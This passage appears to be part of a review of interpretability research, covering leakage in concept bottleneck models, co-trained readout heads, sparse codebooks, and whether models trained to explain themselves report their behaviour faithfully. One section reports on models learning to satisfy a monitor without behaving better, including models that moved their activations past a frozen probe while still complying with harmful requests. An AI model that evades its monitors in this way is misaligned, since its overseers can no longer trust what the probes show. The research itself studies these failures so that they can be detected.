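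Whichever training scheme is used, a model may predict a concept from parts of the image unrelated to it. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to highlight the parts of a photograph that affected the prediction of "wing pattern", and the highlights covered the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. An independently trained network can learn to recognise a species and then report the wings that the species usually has. The labels encourage this, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. However, the highlighting methods have faults, and Margeloiu and colleagues accept that these methods may be poorly suited to this use.

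### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to increase λ. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, this reduced leakage but never eliminated it when the estimates were probabilities, and it worked less well when they were unbounded scores. Training became unreliable when λ was 10 or more. On one simple dataset, only three runs in five exceeded 90% accuracy. Accuracy also fell as λ increased if the list of concepts was incomplete.

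A stricter remedy is to round every estimate to yes or no. Both 0.91 and 0.94 become 1, so the predictor can't distinguish them. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, introduced these hard concepts in 2022, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes them as an ad hoc limit on information. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) attributes a variant to Havasi and colleagues. In this variant, the program treats each estimate as a probability, draws yes-or-no answers at random many times, and averages the predictions. For the two invented birds, the answer to "brown wings" would be yes in 91% and 94% of the draws. Because the predictor receives only a yes or a no each time, its average predictions for the two birds could differ by at most three percentage points.

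Even with rounding, a jointly trained network could learn to pass on extra information by predicting a concept incorrectly. Parisini and colleagues therefore combine hard (rounded) concepts with independent training, and these models scored close to zero on the team's leakage measures.

How much accuracy a hard model loses depends on whether the concepts cover the task. With complete concept lists, predictors given the true values were at least 99.9% accurate on all five of Parisini and colleagues' datasets. Accuracy fell to 83.6% with only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, to 84.0% with 10 of 18 skin lesion concepts, and to 65.5% with four of six concepts for coloured shapes. These figures are roughly the best a hard model could achieve, since it also makes mistakes about the concepts.

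Developers can avoid that loss by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that passes the missing information to the predictor. They hope the named concepts will then carry no extra information. Havasi and colleagues also tried a version of this. A side channel can restore accuracy, but the explanation no longer covers everything that affects the answer. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel might duplicate a concept, so that correcting the concept would have less effect. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three hidden numbers, an extra unnamed unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes learned the named ones, while the named estimates still leaked information.

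### Measuring the leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's estimate and its true value reveal about the answer. For concept i, with ĉᵢ for the estimate, the concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the estimate or the true value reduces it. If species A and B are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. "Brown wings" is true of both, so knowing its true value doesn't help identify the species, but the estimates 0.91 and 0.94 are enough to identify it with certainty. The leakage score is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the estimates provide about one another than the true values do.

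Measuring a model doesn't reduce its accuracy, and developers can use the scores to choose λ. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost when true values replaced the estimates ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. CTL is therefore useful for warning of this loss, but developers should also test the corrections directly.

Others have proposed similar measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's estimates of them, and counts it as leakage if the second performs better. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues also use classifiers to estimate the extra information. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the choice of classifier.

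A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' scores to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, and two designs with richer representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth had only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Language models with named concepts

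*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the design to text. Its models, called CB-LLMs, have a layer of concepts inside the language model, followed by a linear layer that makes the prediction. They match the accuracy of an ordinary language model and scale to classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. An earlier method was practical for only 250 samples from each dataset because it had GPT-4 label the concepts in every text.

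Equal accuracy could mean that the concepts cover the task, or that the concept values leak. The one-concept models for knee X-rays were also nearly as accurate as the full ones. Telling these possibilities apart would require true concept values to compare with the model's estimates. According to *Concept Layers* (2025), CB-LLMs rely on another language model to generate their concepts, so such values may not be available. Parisini and colleagues recommend testing image models of this kind on human-annotated data, with the annotated concepts as the bottleneck. The same test would work for text. The leakage scores above come from images and tables, so they don't show how much a CB-LLM leaks.

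Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no manageable list of concepts can determine every next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how CB-LLMs add an unnamed pathway beside the concepts and use adversarial training to remove concept information from it. This generally means training a second model to recover the concepts from the pathway while training the pathway to prevent that recovery. If this works for "sport", turning that concept off should affect the text, because the unnamed pathway doesn't hold a copy of the same information.

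Adversarial training addresses only one direction of the duplication that Koh and colleagues warned about. It keeps named information out of the unnamed pathway, but it doesn't keep unnamed information out of the concept values or limit how much of the text depends on the unnamed pathway. An auditor would want to measure both of these before treating the active concepts as the reasons for what the model wrote.

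### Can people still correct a leaky model?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. In practice, lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from what a correction changes, so that the information remains after the correction and the concept still works as intended.

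The proposal is to add a further term to the training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x, with every concept set to its true value)), y).

This term penalizes the model for wrong answers after a full set of corrections. The code for species A and B would incur a high penalty, because setting "brown wings" to 1 destroys it. The model would incur a lower penalty if it encoded the difference between the species somewhere that a correction doesn't change.

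Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. Corrections did not improve the model without the new term, but they did when the term was weighted strongly. Before any corrections, the strongly weighted model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, though the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Part of the 26-point gap may come from the independent model handling mistaken concept estimates poorly, since Parisini and colleagues' predictor reached 83.6% from the true values of 22 bird concepts. Still, after several corrections the side-channel model was more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so it was probably using information from outside the list.

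These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful correction, but they are less convincing about interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in each model for each species, and on average 4.3 of the five matched. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.5. But the leaky model has 500 other inputs, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The overlap therefore shows that the model uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but it doesn't show how much of the model's decision they account for.

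Corrections can even succeed because of leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept with two vectors, one for its presence and one for its absence, and a correction selects between them. Because the vectors can hold a lot of other information, removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely affects such a model's accuracy. Training also includes corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the model had learned to put more information about the answer into the vector that the concept's true value would select. A correction then helps partly by giving the predictor this hidden information.

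An auditor should mind this leakage, though a birdwatcher who only wants the right species may not. Suppose the bank builds a loan model with "income" and "repayment history" as its concepts, and past decisions also depended on postcode. The new loss term rewards the model for capturing anything in the application that helps to predict those decisions, so the postcode would go into the side channel. Correcting an applicant's income would still have a sensible effect, so the model would pass every test of correction while refusing people because of where they live. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain an incomplete task either, and that partial explanations are useful. This is fair, but without a side channel the bank's model would at least have no direct access to the postcode. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can severely weaken corrections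 when new data differ from the training data.

All these tests simulate an expert who never makes a mistake. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people to classify emails or sparrows, some of them with help from a bottleneck model with six concepts. The researchers trained the model's parts independently and gave the predictor yes-or-no values, so leakage did not limit the benefit of editing concepts. On sparrows, people who could edit the concepts were right 83% of the time, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, and those without help 73%. The four-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. It grew to seven points and became significant when the researchers left out the 35% of people who never changed a concept, but those who remained may have been more careful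 to begin with.

On sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. If one of a bird's six concepts is wrong, they would fix about 0.33 errors and introduce 0.25 per bird, although they may have made some of the changes as experiments. On emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgment, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and were no more accurate when they intervened than when they didn't. A leaky model that improves when it receives every true value may therefore improve much less, or not at all, with the corrections people make.

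## Can the explained model be trained so that its activations are easier to read?

A concept bottleneck makes every prediction pass through a list of named quantities, and the list usually leaves something out. A less restrictive approach puts no such limit on a language model's computation, but adds a term to its training loss to keep certain information easy to read from its activations. Training on this term changes the explained model's weights, and could improve the score without making the activations more informative.

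### Linear heads that train with the model

Dingeto proposes RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which attaches small linear predictors, or heads, to one layer of a language model. Each head predicts a fact about the text, such as whether the word "goal" appeared in the last 64 tokens. A program can check these facts, so nobody has to label anything. Training updates the model and the heads together to minimise L_LM + w · L_φ, where L_LM is the language-modelling loss, L_φ is the heads' prediction loss, and w is the weight given to L_φ. L_LM is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

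Suppose the head for "goal" has weights u and outputs a probability q that the word appeared. With y = 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, the gradient of the head's loss with respect to the activation is

w(q − y)u.

If the word appeared and q is only 0.5, training moves the activation in the direction u and adjusts u to fit the activation. Fitting an ordinary probe adjusts only u, because the model is frozen.

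No text passes between the model and its heads, so they can't develop a private code in its wording. They could still adapt to each other in ways that make the heads' scores misleading, so Dingeto discards the heads when measuring the result and fits new probes to the finished model.

### Why the facts come from outside the model

Another method needs no facts. When an explainer can't reconstruct part of an activation, developers could train the model to move the activation toward the explainer's reconstruction. Dingeto tried this in the small synthetic setting where private codes had appeared. At every strength tested, the training erased facts that probes could previously recover. New probes also failed to recover them, so the information was gone rather than moved to another direction. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) did not change.

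For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first identifies a story's main character, and the second is 2 if the story takes place in a forest and −2 if it takes place in a market. The reconstructor recovers the first number but always outputs 0 for the second, so the squared error is 4. The explainers could reduce the error by describing the place. But if the explained model is trained too, it is easier to set the second number to 0 for every story. The reconstruction is then perfect, but no probe can determine from the activation whether the story takes place in a forest or a market.

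The language-modelling loss won't prevent this if the model doesn't need the second number to predict later words. Dingeto's stories don't mention the place or the object again after the point where he reads the activation. Even when a fact does matter later, a transformer can often attend to the earlier tokens that mentioned it. So unchanged perplexity is poor evidence that an activation has kept its contents.

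Researchers call this representation collapse, a well-known problem in image models. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) trains a network to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. The simplest way to match is to give every photograph the same output. The network avoided this only when training used a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as fixed during each update. Without it, the loss quickly reached its minimum, the outputs became constant, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was 0.1%, no better than guessing. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) found that a stop-gradient also prevented collapse in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's training loss no longer fell to extremely low values, but its accuracy stayed high.

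A stop-gradient on the activation would also prevent the collapse in Dingeto's experiment, but it would stop the loss from changing the model. Only the explainers would learn, as in an ordinary natural language autoencoder. RECAP can let the model change without this collapse because its targets are outside the model, and an activation that is the same for every story can't predict facts that differ between stories.

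### What RECAP achieved in small models

In the synthetic setting, new probes recovered every chosen fact perfectly in all five runs. Loss rose by 0.001 nats, which would lower a probability of 0.5 for the correct token to 0.4995. The heads could not predict facts that the story had not yet mentioned at the point where Dingeto read the activation, which is evidence that their predictions came from the activation.

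Dingeto then trained new verbalizers and reconstructors on these models with the same procedure that had produced codes in ordinary models, but no codes appeared. For the story about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass, the new description correctly included her name, the forest and the compass, and changing any of these lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. The description also contained two predictions about what would happen next, a correct one about the juggling and an incorrect one about the ending, but changing either had no effect on the score.

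Codes disappeared even when the heads covered only one of the facts. Dingeto expected them to move to the other blanks in the description and can't explain why they didn't. The result comes from one scenario and one random seed, so it is only weak evidence that covering a few facts would keep codes out of the whole description.

The next test used Pythia-160M, a real language model with 160 million weights. Dingeto trained it further on ordinary text while heads on its sixth layer predicted whether each word in a chosen set had appeared recently. The control model had the same further training without the heads.

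| Chosen words | Head loss | Weight w | Added language-modelling loss (nats) | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | None | None | None | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Plain | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.79–0.81 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The 0.010-nat increase in loss for 64 words is too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%. An activation in this model has only 768 numbers, so keeping 512 facts readable may leave too little room for other information.

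With 512 words and the plain loss, the heads reached a low training loss, but new probes could read nothing extra from the activations. A developer who watched only the heads' loss would have missed this failure. Most of the words were rare, and a head can get a low loss on a rare word by always predicting that it is absent. If a word appears in one passage in 100, a head that always gives it a probability of 1% has an average loss of 0.056 nats. The balanced loss gives the few passages that contain the word as much total weight as all the others. The best constant prediction is then 50%, with a loss of 0.69 nats, so telling the passages apart can reduce the loss much more.

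More readable activations helped the verbalizer less than they helped the probes. When a new verbalizer for the RECAP model named one of the 64 words, the word had appeared 44% to 46% of the time, compared with at most about 6% for the control. It also found 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% for the control, so its higher accuracy did not come only from making fewer claims. But a probe set to find the same share of the words would have been right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger explainer, a direct reward for truth and several other changes, and none closed this gap.

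RECAP also did not clearly remove codes from the real model. At the most sensitive threshold, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the control verbalizer's words, though only 6% were true. With RECAP, it depended on 78% of the words and 44% were true, so the gap between the two percentages fell from 42 to 33 points. At the threshold of 0.05 that Dingeto uses elsewhere, the gap fell only from 23 to 21 points.

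The probes are more useful than the prose descriptions for catching false claims. Dingeto simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that gives the best reconstruction score. The score barely fell, but a probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the control model. For words the heads had not covered, RECAP gave no advantage even when the adversary picked false words at random (an AUC of 0.66, against 0.70 for the control).

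Most of the improvement in readability also disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto removed the heads and kept training the model on other text. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved more of it, but only about 37% to 55% of the original gain in AUC for detecting words remained after 2,000 steps. A company that adds RECAP early and then fine-tunes its model for months would probably have to keep the heads throughout. All of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it comes from single runs.

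### Fitting a model to a sparse code

RECAP requires someone to choose the facts. Other methods try to simplify a model's activations in general and leave people to work out afterwards what the parts mean. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built a learned dictionary of vectors, called codes, into a pretrained network. At each chosen layer, the network compares its activation a with every code and replaces it with the sum of the k most similar ones:

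a → Σ cᵢ, over the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a.

Later layers receive only this sum from that part of the network. Training updates the network and the codes together, using the ordinary language-modelling loss and a reconstruction loss that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. A stop-gradient on the activations makes the reconstruction loss move only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found the stop-gradient important for preserving the network's abilities. They also tried freezing the network and fitting only the codes, which worked significantly worse.

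The clearest results come from a small network that learned to follow a random map of 100 states. Codes for individual states identified them with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the active codes with those of another state made the network's next predictions almost match those for the new state. This replacement tested faithfulness and showed that the network uses the codes as their labels suggest.

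But this network, which allowed one code at a time in each codebook, had lost much of its ability. Only 64% of its moves were legal, compared with 97% for the original. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a person would then have far more codes to read.

A language model with 410 million weights also became considerably worse when codebooks were added to its attention heads, with eight active codes each. Its loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, slightly above that of an ordinary model with 160 million weights (2.72). Activating codes for football increased the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%, so these codes influence the model. But they may not account for most of what it computes, since the other half of each layer had no codebook and could pass on any information.

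Low-rank adaptation is a way to fit a model to its explainer that changes the model less. Developers insert a trained sparse autoencoder into a trained language model, so that later layers receive the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the true activation. This usually makes the model's predictions worse. They then freeze the autoencoder and the original weights, and train an adapter that adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to each weight matrix W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the autoencoder inserted.

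The adapted model predicts better with the autoencoder in place, and its features also score better on several other benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. But the training loss measures only how well the model predicts from the reconstruction, not whether the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" still means that after the adapter has changed the layers before it. Any explanation also describes the adapted model, so an auditor has to check that people are using that version.

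*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* describes training a language model and its sparse autoencoders together from the start. The researchers divided the reconstruction loss by the size of the activations so that the model couldn't lower the loss just by shrinking them. For example, an activation of 10 with a reconstruction of 9 has a squared error of 1. Dividing both numbers by ten reduces the error to 0.01, but the reconstruction is still 10% off. In a tiny model trained on Shakespeare's text, new autoencoders fitted after training gave better reconstructions at most layers for the same number of active features, and the model's own loss did not get worse. The test measured only sparsity and loss, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could improve both by merging several concepts into one feature, which would make it harder to understand, though they saw no sign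 of this.

Takahashi and Inaba (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, make the sparse features the model's actual hidden states. When an autoencoder trained on a finished model fails to find a concept, the autoencoder may be at fault, or the model may not represent the concept at all. Building the features into the model removes this ambiguity. They also changed the model's output by intervening on individual neurons, so their evidence isn't limited to measurements of loss.

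Researchers can also make a model simpler without training an explainer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most weights are zero. A circuit is the set of units and connections that a model needs for a task. On simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The researchers checked that each circuit was enough to do its task and that removing it severely damaged performance. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a better reconstruction, and there was no explainer for the model to adapt to.

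### Can a model learn to satisfy its monitor?

In 2025 experiments cited by Dingeto, Baker and colleagues found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor without behaving better. Some researchers therefore want to keep interpretability tools out of training, so that auditors have a test the model has never trained against. Dingeto argues that RECAP avoids the problem by using outside facts.

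The argument is sound, at least about the incentive. A model can avoid the penalty from a monitor that looks for signs of deception by making every activation look honest, including those that accompany lies. A RECAP head has to answer "yes" when a word is present and "no" when it is absent, so the model gains nothing by making all texts look alike. As the 512-word test showed, this protection depends on a loss that a constant answer can't minimize.

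Auditors care more about deception than about whether a text contains a certain word, and they usually want the model to stop deceiving as well as to reveal it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests a loss that penalizes activations that a probe classifies as harmful or dishonest. With a frozen probe, training moved the models' activations across the probe's boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests.

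The researchers then refitted the probe on already labeled texts after every update of the model, which worked much better. Harmful compliance fell. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, the score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. After training, new linear probes detected dishonesty about as well as before, and they detected harmfulness with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training.

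Outside labels therefore seem to help even when the loss also pushes the model toward one answer. But the models didn't always behave as a developer would want. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". At most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many were broken text. The main detection test used labelled texts that the trained models had not written, so it shows that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch them hiding something in their own answers.

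In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) worried that refitting a probe during training would do more damage than keeping it frozen. A model that evades a frozen probe can remain readable to a new one, but training against a probe that keeps adapting might eventually make the model unreadable to any probe. The results with refitted probes are evidence against this at the training strength tested, though longer or stronger training could still have that effect. Nanda argues more broadly that developers already optimize imperfect measures of behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether optimizing internal measures is more dangerous.

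Avoiding probes in training doesn't necessarily keep a model's activations readable. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model to prefer the less toxic of two responses. When they used a probe to choose the better response, toxic outputs fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes trained afterwards had an AUC of 0.93. When they used an ordinary text classifier instead, toxic outputs fell to 11%, but new probes had an AUC of only 0.77. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly chance.

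The interpretability company Goodfire has another way to stop a model from directly changing a probe's input. It computes the reward with probes that read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't earn a reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes misclassify.

Labels based on outside facts can also cover whether what a model writes is true, without rewarding the model for looking truthful. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares plain linear probes with probes trained jointly with an adapter on the model. Both are trained to distinguish invented names and other entities from real ones. The adapter raised the AUC on long answers from above 0.85 to above 0.89, but the detector still missed about a third of the invented entities when it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. Auditors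 want to know whether a model's statements are true, but this approach doesn't extend to its motives, because nobody has reliable labels for those.

A model also may not use the outside facts it is trained to store. Dingeto found that replacing the activation that held the chosen facts hardly changed the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank trained its loan model to keep each applicant's income readable. The model could store a copy of the income that the head can read but no later layer uses, and still decide by postcode. A probe would read the income correctly, but the inspector would have to change the stored income and see whether the decision changed to find out whether the model used it.

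## Does a model trained to explain itself report its own behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a model uses an input by changing that input and rerunning the model, and they can also use the results as training data. In the most common design, they give a language model multiple-choice questions with and without an added line such as "Hint: B". If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, they train it to say, when asked what would happen without the hint, that its answer would change to C.

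In a self-explaining neural network, the explanation is a step in computing the answer. Here, the model gives its answer in one context and its explanation in another, and the two may disagree. The same weights produce both, so training the explanation can change the answers. If the model stops following the hint during training, the explanation "my answer would change to C" becomes false, although it was true when the researchers recorded it.

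### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the explained model and asking it only about the frozen original. To test whether the copy would explain the original better than a different model could, they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and, separately, Llama 3.1 8B to report how the original Qwen3-8B responds to hints. The trained copy's reports were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's and 8.9% for an untrained copy's. The untrained copy predicted that the answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, when it actually changed in about half.

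The trained copy may not need special insight into itself to do this. It can answer the question as if the hint were missing and report that answer, which will often match the original's. Llama, by contrast, has to predict answers that differ from its own.

Other results suggest that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether the two are the same model. At describing features of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, but the older Llama 3 8B did just as well, with 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 74.1 at best, so its greater size did not make up for being a different model.

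### When training changes the behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained the explained model itself. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without hints, wrote the correct reports, and updated all of the model's weights to minimise

average of −log p(e | q) + λ · average of D(M₀(x) ‖ M(x)).

Here q is a question about the hint's effect and e is the correct report. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to compare the answers of the model in training, M, with those of the original, M₀. λ sets the strength of the penalty for changes in behaviour.

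Some behaviour changed even with λ = 1, which made it possible to test what the model had learned. Suppose the original model answered B with the hint and C without it, but the trained model answers C either way. If the trained model has only learned its labels, it will still predict that removing the hint would change its answer, whereas if it reports its own behaviour, it will predict that the answer would stay the same.

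The trained model's reports matched its own current behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours implied different reports, the trained model's report matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it in models that judged people's conduct in Reddit posts (82%) and in models that explained whether a user's stated role would affect a refusal (63%).

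Without the second term, coupling disappeared, and the model's reports matched the old labels better than its own behaviour. Its answers also drifted much further. Both answers to a question, with and without the hint, stayed the same during training in only about 54% of cases, compared with about 86% with the second term. Nearly all of this drift was in the answers given with a hint, so training the model only to describe its response to hints had changed how it responded to them.

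Guo and colleagues also found some evidence inside the model by replacing activations at many layers and positions and measuring the effect on the answer and on the report. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the coupled model, 0.53 in the model trained without the second term, and 0.20 before any training. This suggests that the coupled model's answer and report rely on some of the same computation. The link was weaker for the answer without the hint, and it appeared in only one of the two directions they tested.

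### How much the labels must agree with the behaviour

Guo and colleagues tested what coupling depends on by rewriting the labels at every training step. They set a fraction ν of the labels to match the model's current behaviour and each of the others to a different answer chosen at random. When ν was 0.7 or higher, the reports followed the model's current behaviour. At 0.6 or lower, they became inaccurate about both the current and the original behaviour. At every ν, the trained model's behaviour matched the original's only about half the time, so staying close to the original can't explain the difference in accuracy.

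A plausible explanation is that a model can't predict which labels are wrong if the errors are random, so the simplest rule that fits most of the labels is to report what it would do itself. When too many labels break this rule, the model gains little from learning it.

The threshold may not hold generally, because it comes from one model and one task, with a learning rate five times the usual one. At the usual rate, random labels did little damage even when ν was low. Guo and colleagues also tried labels recorded from Llama 3.1 8B. These labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen's reports still matched its own behaviour better than they matched either model's original labels, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, higher learning rates moved the behaviour further from the labels but strengthened the preference for current behaviour. Small adapters produced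 no coupling. Guo and colleagues accept that agreement is only part of the explanation.

The model's explanations also tracked behaviour it had just learned. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense science questions, such as which label a fictitious crystal receives, without training it to explain those answers. It correctly reported the effect of a hint on 90.5% of these questions. A model trained to explain but not taught the nonsense answers predicted the effect only at chance level. The original model's reports also continued to track its behaviour when the researchers mixed in more ordinary training data, including the kind of warm, empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic.

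Developers who use joint training may therefore not have to repeat their experiments each time the model changes. A fixed set of reports can be enough if the model's behaviour stays reasonably close to what the reports describe. But the explanation loss changes that behaviour, so developers need something to keep it stable. They also have to test the finished model's reports against its behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of cue, with reports in a fixed format, so it is unclear whether coupling would extend to freely written explanations.

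### Does an explanation help someone predict the model?

Researchers usually have no correct report to compare a freely written explanation with, so they test its simulatability, which is how well it helps a reader predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that early tests used human readers, which made them hard to scale. Language models now often replace human readers, but they can predict the answer without using the explanation.

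Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by having each reader predict twice. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to say what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain is

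NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is 1 if the explanation removes every error, 0 if it doesn't help and negative if it misleads.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They had not trained any of the models to explain themselves. Explanations by Qwen3-32B raised the predictors' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, removing about a third of the errors. Across all the models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

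The gain from explanations depends on the predictor. The weakest of the five predictors improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%, for an NSG of 34% and 23% respectively. Weak predictors expect the first model's answer to change too often. When that model gave the same answer in both cases, the weakest predictor wrongly expected a different one 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting this bias, which an explanation might do without being especially faithful.

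Tests with explanations from other models support the same conclusion. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from averages between 30% and 36%. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but another model's explanations provided most of the benefit.

An average can also hide serious failures. About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

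### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on behaviour that arises in ordinary use. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model. Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such investigations into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour.

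They trained two Qwen models to answer these questions about themselves. Both improved on new conversations, including some from a different source, and on questions about hints, which were not part of the training. They generalized much more broadly than models in earlier work. Both were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, although they helped weak ones. The training would have looked successful if it had been tested only with a weak predictor.

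Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues found a large advantage for self-explanation in the narrower hint task, so this advantage may depend on what is being explained. If a second model can learn just as much from the same experiments, there is little reason to risk changing the explained model by training it. A developer could keep it frozen and train the second model instead. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, which all read activations, did not improve an agent's predictions about the edits, so explainers of this kind are not an obvious substitute.

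### Rewarding faithful explanations

A model that can answer a direct question about a hint may still leave the hint out of its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* after training models on yes-or-no labels. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the explanation itself. One question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", they reward the explanation for mentioning the word. If the answer stays the same, they reward it for leaving the word out.

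Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. They also report gains for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer. But these figures match those for the yes-or-no training to three decimal places, so some may be misprints.

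High scores on the rewarded test are expected, so tests that played no part in the reward are more informative. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines "faithfulness gain transfer" as the score on such a test after training minus the score before. Cheah and colleagues found that the gains carried over to new datasets with the same kind of insertion but hardly at all to the other kind. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions, but Qwen showed no such effect. Neither model improved on random words after training on opinions.

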